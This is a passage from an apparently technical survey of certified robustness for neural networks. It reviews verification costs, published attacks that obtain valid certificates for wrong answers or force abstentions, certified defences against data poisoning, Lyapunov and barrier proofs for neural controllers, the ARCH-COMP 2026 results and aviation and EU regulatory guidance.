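The methods differ enormously in running time. The figures below come from different networks and machines, so only the large differences mean anything.

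| Method | Setting | Time per new input |
|---|---|---|
| Property of a region | any network | a range check |
| Lipschitz limit, rounding included | Murray's networks, laptop CPU | 2 to 16 milliseconds |
| Bound propagation | Murray's image networks, data-centre GPU | 92 to 547 milliseconds |
| Complete verification | De Palma's CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, one GPU | about 11 seconds on average, sometimes with no answer |
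| Randomized smoothing, 100,000 copies | CIFAR-10, 2018 graphics card | 15 seconds |

A camera that takes 30 images a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one. Of the methods that calculate a new certificate, only the Lipschitz check is fast enough, but Murray's CIFAR-10 network has low accuracy even on unaltered images. Bound propagation could check a few images per second. Complete verification and smoothing suit decisions that can wait, such as reading a medical scan. The designers also have to decide what the system does when an input gets no certificate.

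### When to verify again

A quick comparison after a software update can reveal changed decisions, but passing it doesn't restore a proof. Rane selected the 200 training images on which the original model's top two classes were closest, and compared the original's decisions on them with those of each converted version. The comparison caught all 40 conversions of image models that changed at least 0.5% of decisions on the full test set.

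These changes void a proof, wholly or in part:

- **Retraining or fine-tuning.** New weights make a new network, however similar its accuracy, so the team has to repeat every proof.
- **Pruning.** Removing weights or neurons also makes a new network. The old margins carry over only if the team proves a small enough bound on the difference between the two.
- **Quantization or recalibration.** The same applies to each new 8-bit build, including one that differs only in the sample images used to set its scales.
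- **A new preprocessing step.** A new contrast filter can change the radius that a proof covers at the camera, just as rescaling the inputs does. Resizing and cropping change the covered set in less obvious ways.
- **A new runtime version, compiler, kernel, processor or batch size.** The proof about the exact network still stands, but the program may now round differently. A margin allowance that covers any order of addition remains valid if the precision and rounding rules stay the same. Without one, the team has to check the arithmetic again.

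## Attacks and failures a certificate does not cover

A certificate can be correct even when the model's prediction is wrong, which is the central point of a 2025 position paper by Cullen and colleagues. The certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input that the model classifies differently, but it doesn't show whether the original prediction is right. Cullen and colleagues conclude that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, and that calling it a guarantee may give users a false sense of safety.

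Published definitions of certified robustness differ on whether the prediction must match the true label. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) measures the radius to the nearest input whose predicted class differs from the true label. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) requires only that the prediction stays the same or that the defence abstains. The two definitions agree for a correctly classified test image, but a system can compute only the second when it has no label.

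Suppose a classifier recognizes a clean photograph of a stop sign and certifies an l2 radius of 0.5. An attacker then adds a change of length 1.5, and the classifier returns "speed limit" with a certified radius of 0.7. Both certificates are correct. Every image within 0.7 of the altered photograph gets the class "speed limit", and the original is farther away than that. The operator sees only the altered photograph's class and radius, which a real speed limit sign could also produce.

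The second certificate still rules out an attacker limited to changes shorter than 0.7. The two balls also cannot overlap, because an image in both would have two classes, so the attacker needed a change of at least 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2. A certified wrong answer always requires a change at least as long as the sum of the two radii.

Cullen and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same answer for every image and gets a certificate whether that answer is right or wrong.

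### Adversarial images with large certificates

An ordinary attack leaves the image close to the boundary between classes, where its certificate is small or missing. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduced the Shadow Attack, which is designed to move images much further from the boundary. It searches for an altered image whose noisy copies nearly all get the same wrong class. The search penalizes changes a viewer would notice, such as abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels or a shift in colour, but sets no fixed limit on the size of the change.

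The table gives the mean certified l2 radius under randomized smoothing.

| Dataset and σ | Natural images | Shadow Attack images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet, 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had larger certified radii than the unattacked images at every noise level. On ImageNet, their radii were clearly smaller at the two higher noise levels, although the paper's text describes them as larger on average throughout. To save computation, the ImageNet search tried only about ten of the 999 wrong classes, so trying more classes might have found larger radii.

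Deterministic certificates have the same weakness. Ghiasi and colleagues attacked 17 CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP for an l∞ radius of 8/255. About 33% of the attacked images received a certificate for a wrong class, while 28% to 29% of natural images received one for the right class.

*Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2025) shortened these changes by altering only the regions that matter most to the classifier, following the outlines of objects. For one ImageNet photograph with an original radius of 0.40, the Shadow Attack needed a change of length 13.28 to get a wrong class certified at radius 1.14. The new attack, GhostCert, reached 1.23 with a change of length 4. Under the test's settings, 1.23 is the largest radius that a vote of 1,000 copies can certify at σ = 0.5, so the vote for the wrong class was apparently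 unanimous. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, a change of length 4 would alter each value by less than three brightness steps.

The tests used 100 correctly classified ImageNet images per setting and gave the attacker full knowledge of the network. Against an ensemble of three networks at σ = 0.25, GhostCert obtained certificates for a wrong class chosen in advance on more than 80% of images, compared with just over 20% for the Shadow Attack. Success was lower at higher noise levels. When any wrong class would do, Vo and colleagues report close to 100% for GhostCert, but they seem to count abstentions as successes there, so the figures for a chosen class are safer to rely on. They report 30% to 100% against DensePure, the smoothing method with several denoising steps, depending on the length of the change, and the same caution applies.

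When people compared pairs of attacked images, one from GhostCert and one from another attack, they chose GhostCert's as the more natural 58% to 74% of the time. This comparison doesn't show whether a viewer who saw only one image would notice anything wrong.

Both papers stress that these certificates are valid, unlike the false ones that Tobler and colleagues obtained from the faulty GloRo certifier, using inputs that a simple gradient search could find. Correcting the program removes that failure, but a correct verifier can still issue valid certificates for wrong answers.

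### Certificates as a guide for attackers

An attacker can also use certificates to find smaller adversarial changes. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that does this in two stages. While the image still has its original class, no change within the certified radius can alter that class, so the attack jumps past the radius. Once the attack has found an image with a wrong class, that image's own certificate shows how far it can move back towards the original without the class changing. If the image is 1.4 away from the original and has a certified radius of 0.4, the attacker can move it back by 0.39, to a distance of 1.01, and be certain that the class stays wrong. Repeating this step shrinks the change further.

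On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the new attack's median successful change had length 0.83, compared with 0.92 for an ordinary PGD attack, and took 0.53 seconds to find instead of 2.17. On ImageNet the median lengths were 1.14 and 2.05, but part of this larger difference may come from easier images, because the medians cover only successful attacks and the new attack succeeded on 63% of images, compared with 82% for PGD. A reduction of about 10%, as on CIFAR-10, helps an attacker but does not change which attacks are possible.

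Cullen and colleagues advise operators to keep certificates and vote shares confidential, since anyone who knows σ can turn a vote share into a radius. Their attack still beat the other attacks when it had to estimate σ. Secrecy helps mainly when the attacker can reach the model only through an online service, because someone with a copy of the network can compute the certificates directly.

### Forcing a system to abstain

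A system that certifies each input in operation needs a fallback for inputs without a certificate, such as a human reviewer or a safe stop. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, treat the fallback itself as the target. If the model abstains on a share a of inputs, the average cost per input is

cost of the model + a · cost of the fallback.

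Suppose a reviewer needs 10 seconds for each image on which the classifier abstains. At a 2% abstention rate, one reviewer can keep up with five incoming images a second. At 90%, one reviewer can keep up with only one incoming image every nine seconds. If images arrive faster than that, the queue grows until the service stops.

Lorenz and colleagues caused the abstentions by adding poisoned images to the training data, equal to 1% of the original set. Each had a white square of 4 × 4 pixels in one corner and a random label. The network cannot learn a stable answer for images with the square, so its margins there are small and certification fails. On MNIST digits, with a network trained by CROWN-IBP for radius 0.02, the verifier certified 97.2% of ordinary test images but only 33.8% of those with the square. Without the attack, it had certified 97.3% of the ordinary images, so an evaluation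 before deployment would have looked normal. An attacker who controlled the whole training process had a larger effect, cutting the certified share from 95.7% to 10.5% at radius 0.04. Existing backdoor defences, adapted to this attack, had little or no effect.

At radius 0.05 the poisoned data had a different and arguably worse effect. The verifier still certified 93.6% of the images with the square. Accuracy on such images averaged 8.8% over the five radii tested, so most of those certificates must have been for the wrong digit, and an operator who accepted every certified answer would have accepted those errors.

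Abstention attacks also work without access to the training data. GhostCert made a smoothed ImageNet classifier abstain on 84 of 100 images at σ = 0.5, using changes of length 2, which were too small to get the chosen wrong class certified on most images. The count was 8 at both σ = 0.25 and σ = 1.0. Vo and colleagues do not explain the difference, so no single one of these numbers is a sound basis for planning a fallback's capacity.

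### Threats outside the usual model

Most certificates cover small changes to pixel values under one measure of distance, and converting a certificate to another measure usually leaves very little of the guarantee. Several realistic threats need separate certificates.

Certificates for l2 and l∞ balls cover rotations poorly, but other certificates cover whole ranges of angles. In 2021 Linyi Li's group used a form of smoothing to certify 30.4% of ImageNet images against every rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction. For a camera moving through a three-dimensional scene, as in the MetaRoom benchmark, the certified movements are far smaller.

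**Patches.** A patch of 32 × 32 pixels covers 2% of a 224 × 224 image. Turning it from black to white changes the image by an l2 distance of 55, while l2 certificates for ImageNet seldom extend beyond 2. Voting over parts of the image, such as the vertical bands described earlier, gives a separate certificate against patches. In 2022 Chong Xiang's group certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against a square patch of this size in any position.

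**Physical objects.** An attacker with a sticker or a printed pair of glasses is not bound by a limit on how much each pixel can change, so the closest available guarantee is the one for patches. That guarantee allows any content inside the patch, so it covers changes in the sticker's lighting or print quality. However, it holds only up to a set patch size. A sticker on a road sign that covers 2% of the image at 20 metres covers 8% at 10 metres, so a vehicle can lose the guarantee as it approaches the sign.

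**Poisoned training data.** A certificate for a trained network remains valid if an attacker tampered with the training data, but it does not cover how the tampering changed the network's predictions. In 2020 Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published a method that certifies predictions against such tampering. They split the training set into many parts, train one network on each, and predict the class with the most votes. An added image ends up in only one part, so it can change only one vote. If 150 of 250 networks vote for the right class and 60 for the closest rival, the right class still wins by at least 106 to 104 after an attacker adds 44 images.

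With this method they certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. For comparison, the 1% that Lorenz and colleagues added is about 600 images on MNIST and would be 500 on CIFAR-10. In *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023) instead use a training loss with a certified level of robustness to altered inputs and poisoned data together.

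Average results can hide the effects of unusual training data. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) planted special examples, called canaries, in the training set. When canaries made up 1% of the training set, the overall robustness of a smoothed classifier hardly changed, but its mean certified radius was 0.449 on regular examples and 0.061 on the canaries. With CROWN-IBP, the radii were 0.0459 and 0.0090, and about 4.6% of the canaries had a radius of zero. Anyone who judges a model by its certified accuracy should therefore also check the radii on the groups of inputs that matter most.

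### Fog, frost and other shifts in the data

Certified accuracy predicts performance in operation only if the new inputs resemble the test images. A camera in use may record fog or low sun that is missing from the test set. In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) compared three training methods for smoothed classifiers by their average certified radius on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. They counted the radius as zero for any misclassified image.

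Noise and compression artefacts vary from pixel to pixel, while fog, frost, snow, brightness and contrast vary gradually across large areas. The classifiers did fairly well on the pixel-level corruptions, but on the gradual ones the average radius fell by up to 54% at the highest severity. Other networks, trained for empirical robustness, kept high accuracy on the same images, so the images were still recognizable.

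Sun and colleagues confirmed the pattern using artificial waves, each with an l2 norm of 4. Certified radii stayed large under fine waves, but the average fell below 0.3 under medium and coarse waves for all three training methods. This is consistent with training on Gaussian noise, which differs at every pixel and contains little that resembles fog. Adding training images with waves of many widths raised the average certified radius on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by 18.3% compared with other data augmentation methods.

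A certificate computed for a foggy image remains valid for that image. However, certified accuracy measured in clear weather is no basis for expecting the same certified accuracy in fog. Certificates also exist for changes such as brightness, but they help only with changes that someone thought of in advance.

### Robustness to changes nobody certified

Certified training might still help with ordinary corruptions as a side effect. Mao and colleagues tested this for networks trained with interval-based methods by dividing their accuracy on corrupted images by their accuracy on clean ones. The corruptions came from CIFAR-10-C and a similar set of 15 for MNIST, and none were used in training.

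On MNIST, certified training did better than standard training on most corruptions, sometimes by a wide margin, but failed on brightness. On CIFAR-10, it helped with blur, noise and pixelation but did worse than standard training on brightness and contrast. Adversarial training had broadly the same strengths and weaknesses. A network's rank in certified accuracy poorly predicted its rank on corrupted images, so measuring one can't replace measuring the other.

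The ratio also makes networks with low clean accuracy look better than they are. The MTL-IBP network for radius 8/255 classifies 54.28% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and a standard network 91.27%. If the certified network kept 95% of its accuracy under some corruption and the standard one only 60%, the certified network would have a much better ratio but would still classify fewer of the corrupted images correctly, 51.6% compared with 54.8%.

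The kind of change made to an image seems to matter at least as much as its size, which agrees with the results on waves. Mao and colleagues attribute the failures to distance, since a change in brightness takes the image outside the neighbourhood that training protects. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 is an l2 change of 5.5, but random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is about as large, and certified networks handle noise well.

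The training method can affect a smoothed classifier's accuracy on corrupted images. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) found that its own method, which adjusts the training objective for each image, raised mean accuracy on CIFAR-10-C above that of plain noise training, but adding adversarial examples to the noisy training images did not.

### How far the replies hold

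Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee is still worth having because it rules out every attack within the certified radius. The attacks on certified models all had to exceed that radius, but on CIFAR-10 the median change that the certificate-guided attack needed was only 56% larger than the radius. Getting the wrong class certified as well took a larger change, about ten times the original radius in the two examples that Vo and colleagues illustrate. The argument for a partial guarantee is therefore strong when something outside the attacker's control limits the change, such as the known noise of a sensor, but weak when the attacker only has to avoid notice.

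Others blame how people describe certificates. Much of the 2025 paper supports this view, and "no image within 0.5 of this one gets a different class" is far less misleading than "robust against attack". Cullen and colleagues answer that non-technical users will misread the word "guarantee" anyway and neglect other protections. This is plausible, but they don't measure it, and they call for studies of what users expect. Better wording also would not stop attacks that use certificates as a guide or force the model to abstain.

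Layered defences could use the radius as one signal among several, for instance by sending images with small radii to a reviewer. This might have worked against the Shadow Attack on ImageNet, where attacked images had a mean radius of 0.38 at σ = 0.5 and natural ones 0.61. If the radii were roughly normally distributed, with the standard deviations that Ghiasi and colleagues report, a threshold of 0.5 would have sent about three quarters of the attacked images to review, along with three in ten natural ones. GhostCert, however, would pass such a threshold, because on a single network at the same noise level it produced radii at least as large as those of the original images.

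Cullen and colleagues consider a missing certificate the only reliable signal. A layered system can respond to it by switching to a fallback, without trusting any certified answer to be correct, as long as the fallback can handle an attacker who triggers it on purpose. Monitoring the abstention rate would reveal a sudden increase in such inputs, but not an isolated one such as a road sign with a sticker on it.

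## Using certificates in safety-critical systems

A certificate rules out certain failures of one component, but engineers still have to show that the whole system is safe enough to use. In aviation and similar industries, they do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment.

### How a proof supports a safety case

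A safety case starts with the hazards and then gives evidence that they are controlled. Suppose a network steers a drone that inspects power lines, and the hazard is a collision with a line. A verifier has proved that the network steers away from the line for every sensor reading in a stated range. This proof supports the claim that the drone won't hit a line, but only together with other evidence. Flight tests have to show that the sensors are accurate enough and that the drone responds to commands as the engineers assumed. A monitor has to detect readings outside the proved range, and a fallback, such as a simple controller that backs away and lands, has to take over in time.

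Suppose the readings leave the proved range once in 1,000 flight hours, the monitor misses one such event in 100, and the fallback fails once in 1,000 attempts. If every miss or failed fallback is dangerous, the rate of dangerous events is

0.001 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000011 per hour,

or about one in 91,000 hours. The monitor's misses cause nine tenths of them. A better monitor or a wider proved range would reduce the risk, but a larger proved margin inside the same range would not.

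The usual target for failures that could destroy a large passenger aircraft is less than one per billion flight hours. A manufacturer would need about three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate that with 95% confidence by testing alone. Proofs are attractive because no test campaign can last that long.

If the network is too large to verify, engineers can prove properties of the monitor and fallback instead. Suppose a large network drives a vehicle at up to 30 metres per second, and a simple fallback controller can brake at 6 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres. If switching to the fallback takes 0.2 seconds, the vehicle covers another 6 metres, so the switch has to begin at least 81 metres before an obstacle. This holds however badly the network drives, provided that the vehicle can't exceed 30 metres per second. The guarantee also depends on the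 sensor that measures the distance to the obstacle. If that sensor relies on a neural network, engineers need separate evidence that its measurements are accurate enough.

Aircraft developers plan to use similar arrangements. In a panel reported in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi company Joby Aviation described layers of hardware and software around each learned component that detect a fault, alert the pilot and put the aircraft into a safe mode. Joby's autonomy software uses machine learning only for navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness.

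### Proving that a neural controller is stable

A neural controller reads the state of a physical system, such as its position and speed, and sets a motor or a control surface. Its safety depends on many decisions in a row, so proofs about single decisions are not enough, as the collisions found with ACAS Xu showed. Take a system with one variable,

x′ = 0.5x + u(x),

where x is the deviation from a target, x′ is the deviation one step later, and u is the network's output. Suppose a verifier has proved that |u(x)| is at most 0.3|x| whenever |x| is at most 1. Then

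|x′| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.3|x| = 0.8|x|,

so the deviation shrinks by at least 20% at every step. From a deviation of 1, it falls below 0.01 within 21 steps.

A Lyapunov function V, which has to fall at every step, extends this argument to systems with many variables. If g(x) is the next state under the controller and x* is the target, the conditions are:

1. V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other state.
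2. V(g(x)) < V(x) for every state except x*.

In the example, V(x) = |x| satisfies both conditions. For larger systems, V often contains its own neural network φ. Designers can guarantee the first condition by choosing a formula such as |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + 0.01|x − x*|, which is zero only at the target x*.

The second condition requires a verifier. Li, Zhong and colleagues explain how to join the controller, the model of the physical system and V into a single function,

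F(x) = V(x) − V(g(x)),

which has to be positive. α,β-CROWN checks this over a box of states by splitting the box, as it does for networks with few inputs.

The method fails close to the target because F is zero there. Suppose that, in the example, the verifier can prove only |u(x)| ≤ 0.25|x| + 0.004, where 0.004 comes from its approximations. This bound implies the limit of 0.3|x| only where |x| is at least 0.08. Within 0.08 of the target, the next deviation is at most 0.75 × 0.08 + 0.004 = 0.064, so the system stays within 0.08 once it gets there. That is enough for many uses, although it doesn't prove that the system reaches the target exactly. Li, Zhong and colleagues include a similar tolerance in their sample code, which requires V(g(x)) < 0.9 · V(x) + 0.000001. This guarantees that V falls wherever it is above 0.00001.

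A proof over a box also doesn't guarantee that the system stays in the box. Let V = x₁² + x₂² on the square where both variables run from −2 to 2. A system could move from (1.9, 1.9) to (2.6, 0), which lowers V from 7.22 to 6.76 but takes the system outside the square, where the proof doesn't apply. The guarantee covers starting states with V below 4, which form a disc inside the square. The system can't leave this disc because V can't rise.

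These guarantees depend on the model of the physical system. If the true coefficient in the example is 0.7 instead of 0.5, the bound on |x′| becomes |x|, and the proof no longer shows that the deviation shrinks. Engineers can allow for this error by proving the condition for a range of coefficients. In the example, the deviation still shrinks by at least 5% a step for every value from 0.4 to 0.65. The proof can also include disturbances such as wind. If the coefficient is 0.5 and wind can add up to 0.02 at every step, the proof guarantees only that the deviation settles to about 0.1.

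### Proving that it avoids unsafe states

A stable system can still pass through a dangerous state on its way to the target. A barrier function B separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. It has to satisfy three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(g(x)) ≤ 0.

The system starts where B is zero or negative and can never move to where B is positive, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

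Suppose the one-variable system starts within 0.5 of the target, and deviations above 0.9 are unsafe. A candidate barrier is B(x) = x² − 0.64, which is zero at a deviation of 0.8. B is at most −0.39 at the starting states and above 0.17 at the unsafe ones. From any deviation up to 0.8, the next deviation is at most 0.64, so B stays negative. The barrier would still hold with disturbances of up to 0.16 per step, eight times as large as the wind in the stability example. A safety argument that needs only a barrier can therefore tolerate much more uncertainty about the physical system than one that needs a small final deviation.

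A verifier checks the third condition in the same way as the Lyapunov condition, except that it can discard any box in which B is provably positive. One common way to find a suitable B or V is to train a candidate function and controller, have the verifier search for states that break the conditions, and continue training on those states until the verifier finds none. The final proof can take many hours, as it did for the simulated quadrotor described earlier.

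### Following every possible path: ARCH-COMP 2026

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system can be in after each step and checks that the set avoids the unsafe states. Typically, the tool bounds the network's output over the current set of states, then bounds the system's motion until the next control step, holding that output constant. This method needs no Lyapunov or barrier function, but its guarantee covers only the computed time span, for example five seconds, whereas a Lyapunov or barrier proof has no time limit.

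The main difficulty is that errors build up. Suppose x′ = 1.2x + u(x) and the network always returns −0.9x, so the deviation shrinks to 0.3x at each step. A tool that bounds 1.2x and u(x) separately doesn't account for both depending on the same x, so its set of possible states grows by a factor of 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1 per step. After ten steps the set is almost 1,700 times as wide as at the start, although the system has practically reached its target. Modern tools therefore express the network's output as a function of the state. CROWN-Reach, for instance, combines the linear bounds of α,β-CROWN with polynomial descriptions of the physical motion.

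ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for tools that analyse physical systems. Its 2026 category for neural controllers had twelve benchmarks and four tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the results, some of which appear here:

| Benchmark | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | keep a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car ahead slows down | all four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
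| Quadrotor with 12 state variables | settle within a narrow altitude band | CORA proved it in 33 seconds, CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | avoid an obstacle and reach the goal in 6 seconds | CROWN-Reach proved it in 135 seconds, CORA in 412 |
| Robot navigation, robust training | the same | all four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 seconds |
| Airplane | stay within limits for 2 seconds | three tools found violations |
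| Spacecraft docking | stay below a speed limit that depends on distance | unsolved |
| Pole balanced on a cart | keep the pole almost still from second 8 to second 10 | CORA proved it for a smaller starting set |

Some benchmarks have several controllers or settings, so there are 23 problems in total. The tools proved 14 and found violations in 7, leaving only the docking and cart problems unresolved.

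Training can make a controller much faster to verify. In the navigation experiment, CORA verified the robust controller, trained on sets of states, about 180 times as fast as the ordinary one, trained on single states.

The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second analysis must cover 500 control steps. CORA succeeded only after reducing the range of each of the four starting variables to 40% of its original width, which leaves under 3% of the original starting set. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the docking problem's difficulty to its non-linear speed limit. The starting set also leaves very little room for approximation error, since the spacecraft's speed in the worst corner is 0.396 against a limit of 0.403. JuliaReach proved the property after halving the range of starting speeds.

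A proof can also depend on how often the controller acts. Three tools verified a controller for a single pendulum, modelled as acting every 0.05 seconds. Immrax models the controller as acting continuously, and in that model the same network violated the property. A proof for one rate therefore does not cover software that runs the controller at another.

In the benchmark on vertical collision avoidance for aircraft, the tools made a different simplification. The property should hold for any acceleration the pilot chooses within the advised range, but the tools fixed one choice at each step, either the middle value or the worst one. The violations they found are also less alarming than they sound, because the property forbids a vertical separation of 100 feet or less during the first ten seconds, when the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation.

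These networks are all small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and twelve inputs, so the benchmarks don't test anything close to a controller that works directly from camera images.

### Research studies and systems in operation

Collins Aerospace, an aircraft-equipment manufacturer, worked with EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, on a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings. EASA's summary of the project, *ForMuLA* (2023), reports that formal methods could check the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several objectives in EASA's guidance, but that the tools needed to scale better. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimates, so people have a chance to catch an error before the next flight. The Collins competition benchmark described earlier concerns networks of the same kind.

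**Cruise altitude.** Collins also developed a small network that recommends a cruise altitude to pilots, replacing a conventional algorithm that takes more computation. Aviation authorities grade software by the harm its failure could cause, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). This function is at level D, and Collins chose something so modest to try out the approval process. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved an "issue paper", a document that sets out how the company can show compliance. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, the evidence consisted of the network's design and operating conditions, its training data and process, and test results. They mention no formal proof. Kyle Ford of Collins told the panel that the work with the FAA took more than a year.

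Joint research by the FAA and the Swiss company Daedalean included flight tests of a neural network that uses a camera to guide landings, as Aviation Week's *FAA, Daedalean Study Machine-Learning In Avionics* reports. Joby has demonstrated an aircraft that taxied by itself and stopped for an unexpected object.

The most detailed public safety argument for a runway system concerns a hypothetical design. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, an FAA-sponsored report, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) consider an aircraft that uses cameras to line up with the centre of the runway after touchdown. They assume assurance level A because steering wrongly at that point could be catastrophic. Three cameras feed three separate units, each with a filter that rejects unusual images and a network that estimates the aircraft's position and angle.

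The network takes only 128 brightness values per image because its original developers cropped and shrunk the pictures to keep it small enough for the verifier Marabou. It was trained on 179,327 images from a flight simulator. Its mean squared error on test images was about 3 by day and 15.7 at night, while a version trained only on morning images had an error of 103 at night. A safety case therefore has to show that the training data cover every lighting condition within the operating limits.

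Paul and colleagues base their argument on three "overarching properties". The requirements must capture what the users need (intent), the software must meet the requirements (correctness), and anything in the software beyond the requirements must do no unacceptable harm (innocuity). A robustness proof could support correctness. Innocuity is harder to show, since engineers can't match each part of a network to a requirement. An ordinary-looking image can also cause a wrong estimate that no requirement on the network prevents. The design therefore relies on the flight management system, which must announce a failure when the three units disagree for ten cycles in a row.

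Comparing three units works well only if they fail independently. If each gave a wrong estimate on one image in 100, independently of the others, two or more would be wrong at once on about three images in 10,000. But darkness or fog affects all the cameras together, so the true figure could be much closer to one in 100. If all three units make the same mistake, they agree, and the system raises no alarm. The announcement also comes after a delay of ten cycles. At ten cycles a second, an aircraft flying at 30 metres per second travels 30 metres in that time.

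Power grid operators repeatedly solve an optimization problem to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading any line. A neural network can approximate the solution much faster, but its answer may exceed a limit. In 2020, Andreas Venzke's group used mixed-integer programming to compute the largest possible violation over an entire range of demand, for grid models with up to 300 nodes. This violation was up to ten times as large as the worst one found by conventional testing, and it occurred at the edges of the demand range. Training the network on a wider range of demand than it would face in use reduced the violation. A program can also easily check each answer at runtime by putting it into the grid equations, and call the ordinary solver if a limit is exceeded.

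None of these accounts describes a neural network in regular service whose safety depends on a mathematical certificate. The proofs come from research studies, and the one network with an FAA-approved route to compliance relied on tests and documentation. An engineer who plans to use a certificate to support an approval should therefore expect to agree on its role with the regulator case by case.

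### What rules and standards require

Conventional aviation standards fit neural networks badly. For example, they require tests to exercise every part of the code, but Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can do this for a neural network because every input passes through all the neurons. Regulators are therefore writing new guidance, but none of the main documents is known to require a formal proof.

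| Document | Status | Position on formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | guidance | open to it as evidence, does not require it |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | proposed specifications | EASA's summary does not mention it |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | industry standard in preparation | no requirement in published descriptions |
| FAA roadmap | strategy | prescribes no method |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | voluntary standard | explains how to use formal methods |
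| EU AI Act, Article 15 | law | silent |

Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, dated March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them. EASA published a proposed third issue on 3 June 2026, with comments closing on 12 August, and says it extends the guidance to advanced automation and further techniques such as reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026). One objective in the existing guidance calls for measurable limits on how far performance can drop on new inputs, which applicants can support with tests and theoretical analysis, including robustness guarantees. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA is exploring formal methods as an acceptable way to show compliance. It will initially accept only networks trained offline on labelled data, and none in components at levels A or B, so a proof alone would not get the runway-alignment network accepted at level A.

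In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) lists robustness testing among the evidence it expects and doesn't mention formal proof. It also states that if a safety activity relies on the output of an AI-based tool without an independent check, the tool needs to be qualified to a level that matches the risk. EASA applies this principle to AI-based tools, but the reasoning fits any verifier. A separate proof checker could provide the independent check and so reduce the evidence needed about the verifier.

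EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025 (NPA 2025-07). According to EASA's summary, they are meant to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add them to the rules for each area of aviation.

The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are preparing ED-324/ARP6983 with regulators from both sides of the Atlantic. The standard sets out a development process for learned components, from data collection to integration in the aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues said the first release was due in mid-2026 and that it would cover only levels C and D. EASA's September paper does not list the standard, so applicants should confirm its status before relying on it.

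The FAA's 2024 roadmap proposes starting with low-risk uses and learning from each, and it favours networks that stay fixed after deployment. In meetings with industry, the FAA listed the characteristics for which it expects requirements and evidence. One is sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. A Lipschitz bound or a robustness certificate is direct evidence of this. The FAA has criticized the draft ED-324 for concentrating on the development process instead of the deployed system. The same criticism would apply to a certificate that assumes exact arithmetic, unless the applicant also showed that it holds for the running program.

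The 2023 standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. It is the closest thing to a common reference for the certificates themselves, but companies choose whether to follow it. The draft of the next part, ISO/IEC 24029-3, defines stability as the ability to produce the same output under specified changes to the input, so a stable system can still give the wrong answer.

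Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It lists adversarial examples and poisoned training data among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate. It sets no radius or error rate and doesn't mention proofs. A provider could use a certificate as part of the evidence, but could also rely on other methods.

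*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, changed the dates. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or education, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Aviation follows a separate route. Under the amendments reproduced in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the EU has to take Article 15 and the neighbouring requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components.

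### Questions for an assessor

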